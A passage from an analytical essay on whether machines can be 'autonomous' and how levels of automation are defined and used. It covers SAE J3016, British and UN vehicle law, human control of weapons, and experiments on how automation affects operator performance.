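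This is a prediction about people, so researchers could test it. They could give two groups the same software, call it "autonomous" for one group and "highly automated" for the other, and count how often each group overrules it. The earlier finding that drivers feel less responsible when a system's name contains "auto" fits the prediction, although that finding concerns a different word.

If no machine can be autonomous, every machine sits at zero on a scale of machine autonomy, so the scale cannot rank them. A scale of delegation would still work, because people can hand over more or less of a job. Sheridan and Verplank's list is such a scale. Its title refers to automation, and Gransche notes that later writers relabelled it a scale for autonomy. He also regards machine "decision-making" as a metaphor, so Level 10, where the computer determines whether to do the job at all, would mean only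 that people no longer keep that choice for themselves. On this reading, the scale needs different wording, but its ten levels can keep their order.

### Whether engineers may define the word for themselves

Engineers can give "autonomy" a narrower technical meaning than it has in everyday use, as physicists do with "work". In physics, a person who holds a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, engineering and computer science have considerably narrowed the meaning of "autonomous systems", although the term remains broad in public debate.

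Physicists agree on what "work" means, but Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) observe in *Reframing AI Discourse* that AI researchers use "autonomy" for several different kinds of computational behaviour. Members of the public tend to take the word to mean something close to human freedom, and imagine a machine with interests of its own. The dispute continues in Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026), which includes "autonomous" among the terms that make descriptions of AI imprecise and misleading.

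Gransche would let engineers keep the word "autonomy" if they separate three senses of it. *Normative* autonomy is the freedom to choose or reject purposes, *strategic* autonomy is the freedom to choose a way of achieving a given purpose, and *operational* autonomy is the freedom to choose and adjust the means. An autopilot that follows a fixed route and works the controls has operational autonomy, and one that also selects the best route for the conditions has strategic autonomy. People still decide whether the journey is worth making, which is a normative question. Gransche considers only the normative sense literal, but he keeps the other two as metaphors so that philosophers and engineers can go on talking to each other.

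The boundary between purposes and strategies is clear for an autopilot, which has a destination, but less clear when the instruction is broad. If a commander tells a drone to protect a convoy and the drone leaves the road to follow a suspicious lorry, it has either chosen a strategy or given itself a new purpose. AI agents with loosely worded goals raise the same difficulty. Gransche's types can therefore overlap, as levels of automation do.

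In *Autonomy*, another philosopher, Michael Wheeler, gives a more substantive account of machine autonomy. He analyses it as a machine's control over its own behaviour, which doesn't require control over every force that acts on it. A footballer, for example, can't control the wind but can allow for it and still take a well-controlled free kick.

Wheeler builds on Margaret Boden's work, which distinguished three aspects of such control. The first is how far a machine's own experience, rather than its original programming, has shaped its behaviour. Two identical robots that have learned in different houses may respond differently to the same obstacle. The second is how far its behaviour emerges from within instead of following an overall plan imposed by a designer. In one simulation, virtual birds form flocks although each bird only avoids getting too close to its neighbours or too far from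 them and keeps to about their speed. The third is how far the machine can examine and change the mechanisms that direct it.

Each aspect comes in degrees, so together they give every machine a position in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space". He thinks full autonomy needs more, including the ability to form a life plan and revise it in light of experience. But he suggests that this too might be built up from mechanisms, whereas Stensson and Jansson think technology cannot have the qualities autonomy requires. They disagree less about present machines. Wheeler says that self-driving cars are autonomous only in the mild sense that people hand over control to them within some domain, and that nobody can blame the car itself for a crash.

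Wheeler's account allows a scale of machine autonomy, but that scale could not replace the existing levels. A driverless metro train that follows a fixed program is at the top of the railway grades but near the bottom on all three of Boden's aspects. A program that learns to sort medical images may rank high on the first aspect even if a doctor has to approve every result. Boden's aspects concern how a machine produces its behaviour, which doesn't determine who has to watch the track or check the diagnosis.

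### Independent of whom, for what and where

Anyone who calls an agent autonomous has to specify what makes it independent and what it is independent from. Dong and colleagues therefore call autonomy a relational property, whereas they regard automation as a property of the object alone. Andrew Williams agrees in his chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO volume, contrasting autonomy with colour, mass and temperature.

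A robotaxi, for example, is independent of a driver when driving on streets that its operator has approved, but it still depends on the people who map those streets and the staff who advise it when it gets stuck. The Irish Times' *We are being sold a fantasy about autonomous vehicles* (2022) reports on research by Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe, who interviewed more than 50 people working with the technology. The article concludes that such cars will always rely on the world around them and on the people who created them.

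A machine can gain or lose independence when its surroundings change. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat does its small task well by itself, but that an ordinary home thermostat would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They similarly note that a US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but relies on the rest of his team, which relies on the wider navy.

This makes autonomy harder to measure, but it is still a matter for engineering. Weight is relational too, since a bag of sugar weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, yet engineers routinely measure weight and only have to say where. Similarly, a company could report that its delivery robot completed 95 of 100 trips in one district, in daylight, without anyone stepping in. That is an ordinary technical result, and it would become misleading only if the company dropped the conditions and advertised the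 robot as "95 per cent autonomous".

Williams wants writers to build the relation into their wording. The volume's recommended phrase, "system with autonomous functions", rests on his definition of "autonomous functioning in a system" as the ability of a machine or program to finish a task without anyone intervening, through behaviour that results from its programming interacting with its surroundings. That behaviour must include at least one of reasoning, adapting to unexpected situations, self-direction or learning. He mentions programming because many existing definitions would also fit an animal.

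The proposal works best in his examples. A writer would say that the designers of a reconnaissance plane had made its flight, target selection and data processing autonomous, rather than calling the plane itself autonomous. This description applies whether or not anyone is on board. The writer would describe a bomb-disposal machine as autonomous within limits set by control-station staff, who also monitor it. Both descriptions specify what the machine does alone, and the second also identifies who keeps overall control.

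The definition is less successful. Williams chose the new phrase to avoid implying that a machine possesses autonomy, but he defines it as an "ability" of the system, which sounds like something the machine possesses. He also doesn't settle what counts as intervention. The staff who watch the bomb-disposal machine may never touch the controls, but the machine might be unsafe without them. If watching counts as intervention, the function isn't autonomous. Otherwise, a machine that needs constant watching can qualify. His difficulties are not unusual. Specialists at a workshop discussed his list of seven characteristics of an autonomous agent, from having goals to adapting, and did not reach a consensus.

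If autonomy is relational, a level means little without its context. J3016 supplies much of this context, because its table specifies which work the driver no longer has to do, and the operational design domain specifies where. "Level 4 driving in central Phoenix, in dry weather" describes the relation more fully than "a Level 4 car", which omits the place and conditions. Some other scales in Williams's survey go further by including the difficulty of the surroundings in the score.

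### Capable without freedom, and free without capability

Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency or self-directedness. French speakers use the first sense when they call an elderly person *autonome* if that person can live without help. An autonomous region is self-directed because it is free from some outside control, whether or not it could produce enough food for its people. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that neither quality guarantees the other.

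NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do much on their own, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail. The opposite case might be a share-buying program that a firm allows to place orders without approval, although the program can't recognise a wrong price in its data and so can't trade safely on its own.

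Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two senses against each other, and identify a different problem in each corner of the chart.

| | Little freedom to act | Much freedom to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | The machine is a burden to its operators | People trust the machine too much |
| **High capability** | People make too little use of the machine | People may not understand what the machine is doing |

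A single number can't show which of these problems a machine has. Suppose the rover scores 9 out of 10 for self-sufficiency and 2 for self-directedness, while the share-buying program scores 3 and 8. Both average 5.5, but the rover's operators should consider giving it more freedom, and the firm should give its program less. Weighting the two qualities differently would separate the averages, but a reader who saw only the result still couldn't tell which remedy a machine needed. A single number would be enough only if the two qualities always rose together. Bradshaw and colleagues present that as a goal for designers, and reaching it takes deliberate effort.

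The two qualities also come from different sources. Engineers can test self-sufficiency if they specify the task and conditions. Self-directedness, in the sense that matters for the rovers, is largely a permission. NASA could have given a rover more of it by changing its own policy, without changing the rover's hardware or software. Bradshaw and colleagues stress that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. The claim that autonomy is not a technical property is therefore about half right, because it applies much better to the freedom people allow a machine than to the machine's ability to cope with that freedom.

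### The people whom the word leaves out

Talk of autonomous machines can also hide the people who build and run them, an effect Johnson and Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness". They recommend distinguishing a computational artefact, such as a program or robot, from an AI system, which includes both the artefact and the people and social arrangements that make it useful. A military drone may select targets by itself, but people decide when to launch it, monitor its flight and can call it back, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

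They do not want to ban the word "autonomy", and they offer a modest definition of it for artefacts, which they develop by comparing simple programs. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but its programmer fixed every step in advance, so they don't count it as autonomous. A share-trading program, by contrast, decides what to buy using market data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie for first place, a version that picks one itself, perhaps at random, is more autonomous than a version that asks its user to choose. Autonomy in this sense increases as a machine responds to more of its surroundings and needs less human intervention while it runs.

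Such a machine is often unpredictable, because its users don't know what information it is receiving. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that designers set limits on this unpredictability. A robot vacuum cleaner may go anywhere on the floor, but it can't climb the walls. A Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users, though it did not learn to use internet banking. These limits are less reassuring for machines with general-purpose tools, such as AI agents that can operate a whole computer.

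Johnson and Verdicchio also reject the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm that nobody can justly answer for. The philosopher who introduced the idea imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave it that goal and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. People did make the choices that led to the injury, but they may not have been able to foresee every harmful combination of those choices, and the need for obstacle avoidance is much easier to see after the accident.

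A crash in March 2018 shows how much the word can leave out. An Uber test car, driving in autonomous mode with a safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Wheeler summarises the preliminary findings of US investigators. The software detected the woman six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but it had no means of braking that hard. Uber's engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car brake erratically, and the company had also switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking.

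Johnson and Verdicchio's measure is based only on human intervention at run time, so a car that approaches a pedestrian without human help counts as highly autonomous at that moment. But the engineers' decision about the brakes, made long before the drive, determined what the software could do in the last second. A scale that records only who steers, watches and takes over during a drive leaves out that decision.

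## The view that levels are conventions, and how they have served users and law

Some defenders of levels of automation see them as conventions, much like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Neither side is inherently correct, and different countries have chosen different ones, but drivers in the same place need to agree. On this view, engineers, drivers and courts need short names for common ways of dividing work between people and machines, even if engineers cannot find autonomy inside a machine. If a level is only an agreed name, it can be judged by whether it is useful but cannot be proved false.

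Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, defended the standard as a convention in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). She said that J3016 "is a convention" and "could be other than it is", but that it was at least "comprehensive and internally coherent". She added that critics could not even argue about it without its vocabulary. She compared J3016 to a constitution because it sets the basic terms and other SAE committees write more detailed definitions that fit them.

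The history of the numbers supports her view. In 2013 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, used its own scale of five levels, 0 to 4, and put every car that needed no human oversight at the top. A year later SAE International split that top level into Level 4, for cars limited to certain operating conditions, and Level 5, for cars with no such limits. A car able to drive anywhere would have moved from Level 4 to Level 5 without being changed, and neither number would have been a mistake.

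Wendling also rejected labels such as Level 2+, saying "There are no in-betweens!" This would be wrong as a claim about machines, because engineers could build seven combinations that no level describes exactly, but it is easier to defend as a claim about a convention. A voting age of 18 puts everyone on one side or the other, with no separate category for 17-year-olds. Similarly, J3016 leaves no feature between levels if each feature gets the highest level whose minimum requirements it meets. This answers most complaints about gaps, but it gives no reason to think that the lines between levels are in useful places.

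Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who have interviewed developers of self-driving cars, accept that the levels gave engineers a much-needed common language. But they object that readers expect a higher number to mean something better or more advanced, so the levels imply that progress means more autonomy and that Level 5 is the goal. People in the industry have treated it as a surprise that Level 3 might be harder to build than Level 4, which is surprising only if each level is assumed to be harder than the last. In 2018, though, John Krafcik, then head of the robotaxi company Waymo, doubted that anyone would ever reach Level 5, because he expected autonomy always to have some constraint.

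This is a complaint about a poor choice of convention, so Wendling could accept it without giving up her view. Stayton and Stilgoe would rather tell the public which roads, weather and infrastructure a car needs. J3016 leaves these conditions to the operational design domain, which has no number and is easily left out. Changing the convention now would be difficult, for the same reason countries rarely change the side of the road they drive on.

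### Whether people assign the same levels

A convention for naming things fails if people give the same thing different names. SAE International, for example, puts prototype robotaxis at Level 4 because of their intended design. Stayton and Stilgoe put them no higher than Level 3 because the cars need a backup driver to stay safe, and think this follows SAE's definition. Someone who went by the backup driver's actual job, which is constant supervision, would choose Level 2.

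The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules, interprets the levels in yet another way. UNECE (2024) treats driver control assistance systems as Level 2, but says they drop temporarily to Level 1 when they provide only steering or only speed control. The level therefore describes what a system is doing at a given moment more than how it was designed, and it can change several times during a trip.

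In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman (2021) complains that people too often describe J3016 inaccurately. One common mistake is to think that a Level 3 driver has to notice objects that the system misses. The driver has no such duty while the system is working properly.

These cases show that informed people can disagree about levels, but not how often they do. Researchers could find out by having many people classify the same features independently, but J3016 would be awkward to test this way. People without the maker's documents might disagree even if every definition were clear, because they couldn't see what the maker intended. Giving them the documents would probably increase agreement, but car buyers and police officers don't have those documents.

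### What drivers understood

Drivers don't need to classify features as long as they know what they have to do themselves. In July 2018, researchers from MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports surveyed 292 people online to see whether they could learn this from the names and definitions of the levels. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* reports that 111 people read J3016's terms and definitions, and 181 read one of three sets of terms written for consumers, with plainer definitions.

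Each person saw six types of technology in random order. For each type, they ticked the jobs they would have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They scored a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left empty.

The average score was 2.77 out of 5. Someone who tossed a coin for every box would average 2.5.

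| Consumer term | Average score for consumer term | J3016 term | Which people understood better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention technology | 3.05 | No driving automation | J3016 term |
| Assisted driving | 3.52 | Driver assistance | Consumer term |
| Supervised driving | About 2.6 | Partial driving automation | No clear difference |
| Self-driving test vehicle | About 2.5 | Conditional driving automation | Consumer term |
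| Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | High driving automation | J3016 term |
| Driverless | 3.06 | Full driving automation | No clear difference |

Each vocabulary did better on two of the six types, but the comparison favoured the consumer terms because the researchers picked the best-scoring term for each type from their three sets. One of the two results in favour of the consumer terms is also doubtful, because one group was asked about a test vehicle with a professional supervisor and the other about a Level 3 car.

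"Conditional self-driving" did worst. It was defined as technology that does all the driving in a limited set of conditions, such as on motorways, so the correct answer was "none of these". A score of 1.62 means that people ticked, on average, more than two of the four driving jobs. Some of them may have been thinking about the rest of the trip, when they would have to drive, so the question itself may partly explain the low score.

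The result for "supervised driving" is relevant to the 2026 edition of J3016, whose new description of Level 2 also mentions supervision. In 2018 a term and definition that mentioned supervision did no better than "partial driving automation". The new description may still help, but plainer wording alone is evidently not enough. The survey is a limited guide to behaviour on the road, because the average respondent was over 60 and people answered from a short text without having driven the cars.

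The researchers concluded that two categories might be enough for the public: "driving", where the technology needs someone in the driver's seat, and "riding", where it can operate with no driver in the vehicle. They proposed this division after the surveys and did not test it separately. It is easy to remember but does not fit Level 3 well. A Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat, so its user counts as "driving" even while reading a book with the system in control. That label is cautious, but it hides the main difference between Level 3 and Level 2.

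### Two kinds of user in British law

Lawmakers have to attach duties and penalties to their categories, so they have more reason than a standards committee to care where the lines are. Britain avoided numbered levels. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The prototype robotaxi therefore isn't travelling autonomously while its employee watches the road, whatever the company plans for the finished car.

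The maker's intention still counts, but the vehicle must also be able to travel safely and legally. The Secretary of State decides whether it can, for stated locations and circumstances. The government can suspend the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction, so a feature that performs badly can lose its legal status in Britain while keeping its SAE level.

Each authorised feature has one of two modes. In the "user-in-charge" mode, someone in the vehicle is in a position to take control but isn't controlling it. In the "no-user-in-charge" mode, no such person is needed, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The definition of a user-in-charge did not come into force when the UK Act became law in May 2024.

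*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, provides that a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of doing so. But the law still treats that person as the driver for other purposes. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user chooses to leave. A user who climbs into the back seat keeps the role until someone else takes over or the feature is switched off.

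These two modes do not correspond neatly to J3016. The Scottish Law Commission, in proposals made with its counterpart for England and Wales, described the user-in-charge as someone who would take over from a Level 4 system. According to vLex's commentary *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*, the commissions' recommended test treats Level 3 as assisted driving, so the person remains a driver. Under that test, a user may have to answer a clear and timely request to take over, but the system must not rely on them to respond to anything else.

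J3016 allows a Level 3 system to rely on the user to notice an evident fault, such as a burst tyre, without a request to take over. A feature that did so would probably fail the British test. A Level 3 feature that always asked the user to take over in good time, and stopped safely if nobody answered, could pass. The British test therefore seems to divide Level 3 features, so a maker who knows only a feature's level cannot tell whether its user would be immune.

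### The UN's vehicle rules

The UN rules also depend on whether a system replaces the driver. Under their text on driver control assistance systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, these systems assist drivers and never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. A Level 2+ car therefore has the same legal position as a basic Level 2 car, however capable its software.

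Separate rules for automated driving systems, the first to apply globally, followed on 24 June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, the rules divide features into ADSF-1, which needs a "fallback user" who can resume control on request, and ADSF-2, which doesn't.

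A person may sit in the driver's seat of a car with an ADSF-2 feature without being its fallback user. SAE International asked for this clarification in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. SAE's proposal also stated that both types of feature must aim to stop the car in a safe place after leaving their operating conditions.

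The categories establish less about a feature than J3016's numbers appear to. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators will rely less on tests with a fixed pass mark than on the maker's safety management, a documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring once it is in use. If a feature is ADSF-2, no user has to be ready to take over, but the maker still has to provide evidence that the feature drives well enough.

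Countries can still translate the new categories back into levels. Under the process described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement considers whether to adopt all or part of a global regulation. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 builds on this regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). We would expect this if levels are conventions, since regulators can share most of the technical content and still choose different names for the categories.

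### Human control of weapons

In weapons law, governments have had trouble agreeing even on the basic term. Experts have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Enemark told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that problems of terminology had often hindered their progress.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) compares two official definitions of an autonomous weapon. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Britain's Ministry of Defence had used a much stricter definition, which required a machine "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction".

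No existing or foreseeable weapon meets the British definition, so a treaty based on it would regulate nothing for now. The American definition covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and the Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, and arguably landmines too. Both definitions are conventions, but a government that picks one has partly decided which weapons the law will cover. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer the American definition as a starting point because it identifies the functions that cause concern, but they don't think it can separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

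The directive also has a category for weapons that operators supervise and can stop. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, forces may use these weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided the weapons do not select people as targets. The permission thus depends on the weapon's purpose and targets as well as how much it does alone.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) instead focuses on the person's role. He adapted earlier levels of automation into five levels of human control and judged each one.

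| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
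| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology: people reason both quickly and automatically and slowly and deliberately, and fast reasoning tends to accept whatever a computer suggests. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Having little time to veto a recommendation makes this worse. His example is the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

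Whether Level 2 is acceptable depends on facts that the level doesn't include. Sharkey warns that a ranked list could lead operators to accept the first target on it, and that distraction or haste could make them miss that a target is unlawful. An operator with ten seconds to choose from a ranked list is at Level 2, and one with an hour to examine a single proposal is at Level 3, yet the second has much more time to think. Sharkey's final conditions for meaningful control include awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack, but they don't mention levels.

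### The case against one standard for all weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini use nearly the same five levels but reject the idea that any one level could suit every weapon. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may work for a fixed target known in advance, but civilians can enter the area after a circling weapon has been launched. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, since it would outlaw defences such as Iron Dome that few people object to. Requiring a supervisor with a veto suits those defences, but a supervisor of ever faster offensive weapons would have only an illusion of control.

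They propose that a person must choose the target, at Level 1 or 2, unless states have agreed on a rule allowing less control for a particular kind of weapon and use. Each rule would have an "if" part, covering the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how predictable it is, and a "then" part giving the required level. For example, if a weapon defends only against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then Level 4 is allowed, at which a person supervises the weapon and can override its choices. Sharkey would reject Level 4 even in that case.

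This is probably the best use of levels as conventions. The numbers provide a vocabulary, and a separate rule determines which level the law requires and where. But the levels still overlap. Some missiles, fired together at a line of tanks, coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile selects its own target, which fits Level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the attack as Level 1, because a person has already chosen that specific line of tanks. They are less comfortable with the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches an area marked by an operator and attacks what it finds there. Both weapons pick a target after launch, but they differ in how precisely a person specified the targets beforehand, which the level definitions do not mention.

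The EU's AI Act avoids such disputes because it has no scale of autonomy and no test for telling one level from another, even though it defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It hardly needs a scale or a test, because most of its duties depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, and needs human oversight, whether it advises a manager or rejects people itself. The vague phrase does little harm as long as no duty depends on how autonomous a system is.

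### The moment of handover

A law can clearly assign responsibility for almost any single second of a trip. But driving errors develop over time, and a crash may begin with the car in control and end with a person holding the wheel.

Suppose a car driving itself on a British motorway issues a "transition demand", giving its user 20 seconds to take over. If the car hits something after 12 seconds, while still driving itself, the user has committed no driving offence. If the user has done nothing after 25 seconds, this immunity from driving offences has ended, unless the harm results from the car failing to deal safely with the user's lack of response. The difficult case is a user who takes the wheel after 15 seconds, finds the car much too close to a lorry, and hits it a second later.

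Under the Act, this user is immune if the collision results from what the car did earlier and does not "also result" from the user driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. If the car and the user's poor driving both caused the crash, the immunity fails. This gives the court a rule for cases where the causes overlap, and the rule favours prosecution. The burden of proof does too, because a user who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. They may need the car's records to do so. The new UN rules require cars to store data about safety-related events, according to AUTOCRYPT.

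The length of the handover matters as much as the rule. Koopman notes that the UN's earlier rules for automated lane keeping gave drivers ten seconds, which he considers too short for complex situations at higher speeds. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 300 metres in that time. Under J3016, a Level 3 user may get no warning at all of an evident vehicle fault. A driver absorbed in a film may not notice a flat tyre, and Koopman points out that people sometimes fail to notice one even when driving.

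Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring the car to handle the situation safely if nobody takes over. Britain does this, and UN rules require a car to bring itself to a controlled stop if its fallback user fails to respond. But a system that can always reach a safe state by itself is Level 4, so the stricter the requirement, the fewer true Level 3 cars a country will allow, and the less the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 matters.

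Regulators are also considering new kinds of handover. One proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let an ADSF-1 feature respond to instructions from a road-safety agent, such as a police officer directing traffic, by transferring control to the fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and Britain proposed in December 2025 that automated driving could fall back to assisted driving. The car would keep steering and braking, but the person would have to start supervising it. The two modes could feel almost the same to the driver, who would go from having no duty to watch the road to being responsible for everything the car did.

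With weapons, the handover may last only as long as it takes to approve or veto a target. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post warns that leaving the decision to a human controller may make that person formally but not really responsible. If an operator has four seconds to stop an attack and cannot check the target in that time, a law could still name the operator as the person in control. Responsibility would then be clear in law, even though the operator had no real chance to prevent the attack.

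## Whether a system's level predicts how people perform with it

A system's level would help designers choose between two proposed systems if it predicted how much people would miss, how hard they would have to work and how quickly they could take over. If designers could infer nothing from the level beyond its definition, they could use it to describe a finished system, but it would be a weak guide to designing a new one.

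The first two views disagree most directly on this question. Kaber expects more data to connect levels to performance, while Jamieson and Skraaning, following Jordan, suspect that the concept of levels is itself faulty. The question matters less to people who regard levels as conventions, because a court can use a level to assign responsibility even if it doesn't predict how the driver performs.

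### Which of two systems is more automated

To test whether more automation changes how people perform, researchers first need to say which system has more of it. Wickens's degree of automation ranks one system above another if it automates more stages, or automates the same stage further. Hospital software that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses, and below software that also runs the infusion pump. Two systems can't be ranked this way if one does more of the analysing and the other more of the deciding, because nobody has a common unit for comparing the two.

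Real control rooms are even harder to rank. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes a reanalysis of a 1998 experiment in a nuclear power plant simulator. Three specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this sorting against records of how many automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how often operators had replaced them by hand. They couldn't reproduce it, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. For example, if one controller runs for an hour in one scenario and twenty devices act for a few seconds each in another, the first scenario is more automated by duration and the second by count.

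### The lumberjack effect

Wickens expects more automation to help in routine work and to hurt more when it fails. He and his colleagues call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness, as Endsley describes in her automation conundrum. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. They would expect a more automated version to make surgeons faster and more accurate in routine use, but to leave them worse off when it makes an error.

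If the claim is true, the best degree of automation depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a more automated version saves 10 seconds on every routine task but adds 200 seconds to the recovery from every failure. With 10 failures in 1,000 tasks, it saves 9,900 seconds and adds 2,000. With 50 failures, it saves 9,500 and adds 10,000. The comparison is less simple where a slow recovery could cause an accident, because no amount of time saved on routine tasks makes up for an accident.

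### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the claim in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked manual work as 0 and the automated versions from 1 upwards. They then ranked the versions by how well people had performed, counting two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

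The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It is calculated by checking, for each pair of versions, whether the more automated one also ranked higher on the outcome. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with every increase. If an experiment has three versions and the most automated one beats the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82. The researchers averaged tau across experiments.

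| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | 0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The last column gives the probability of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference. All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit to routine performance is beyond much doubt. Individual experiments varied widely. People reported a higher workload with the more automated versions in two of the 12 experiments that asked about it, and awareness improved with more automation in two of the 11 that measured it.

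Onnasch and her colleagues found a sharper pattern in six experiments that compared software for analysing a situation with software that also helped choose what to do. The average was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that the main danger arises when software starts helping people choose what to do, since people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of events. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have a score for performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. The researchers also looked for the pattern after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence by itself. It is still a good hypothesis for a new experiment, and would be very useful to designers if it held up.

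The ranks in the meta-analysis also depend on which systems each experiment compared. A system ranked 2 in one experiment might have ranked 1 in another where the other systems were more automated. The results therefore concern having more or less automation than some alternative, and designers can't use them to predict performance at, say, Sheridan and Verplank's Level 6.

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these separately. Air force personnel planning drone routes performed worse in routine work with more automation. More automation made no significant difference for military personnel supervising several drones, or to any of the six outcomes scored for the controllers. Only the pilots did better in routine work with more automation. None of the three experiments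 that measured situation awareness found that more automation reduced it.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments may support predictions about simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to extending those predictions to power plants and cockpits. But four experiments are too few to show that professionals respond differently, and the experiment with pilots is evidence against their objection in one respect. Onnasch and her colleagues cite that experiment as an example of the full trade-off, with worse performance when the automation failed, although they score it only for routine work in their table.

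### Licensed operators in a simulated control room

To get better evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used data from 2002 in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The data came from an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The experiment was not originally a test of the lumberjack effect.

Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. Each crew used four versions, one manual and three with increasing automation. In every scenario, the crew first tested the plant's pressure relief valves for about half an hour, and one valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each made the stuck valve a problem again. The operators were supposed to close a second valve to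 block the leak.

The crews' response times, task performance and perceived workload did not differ significantly between the four versions. To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked the operators after each scenario to rate how important eight readings, such as temperatures or pressures, had been. They then compared these ratings with those of plant experts. Agreement with the experts rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. A test for a steady rise gave a p-value of 0.01, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation the test considered.

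By contrast, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the automation worse at higher degrees of automation and reported more trouble keeping track of the procedure, according to Jamieson and Skraaning. Both effects were statistically clear.

### Whether it was a proper test

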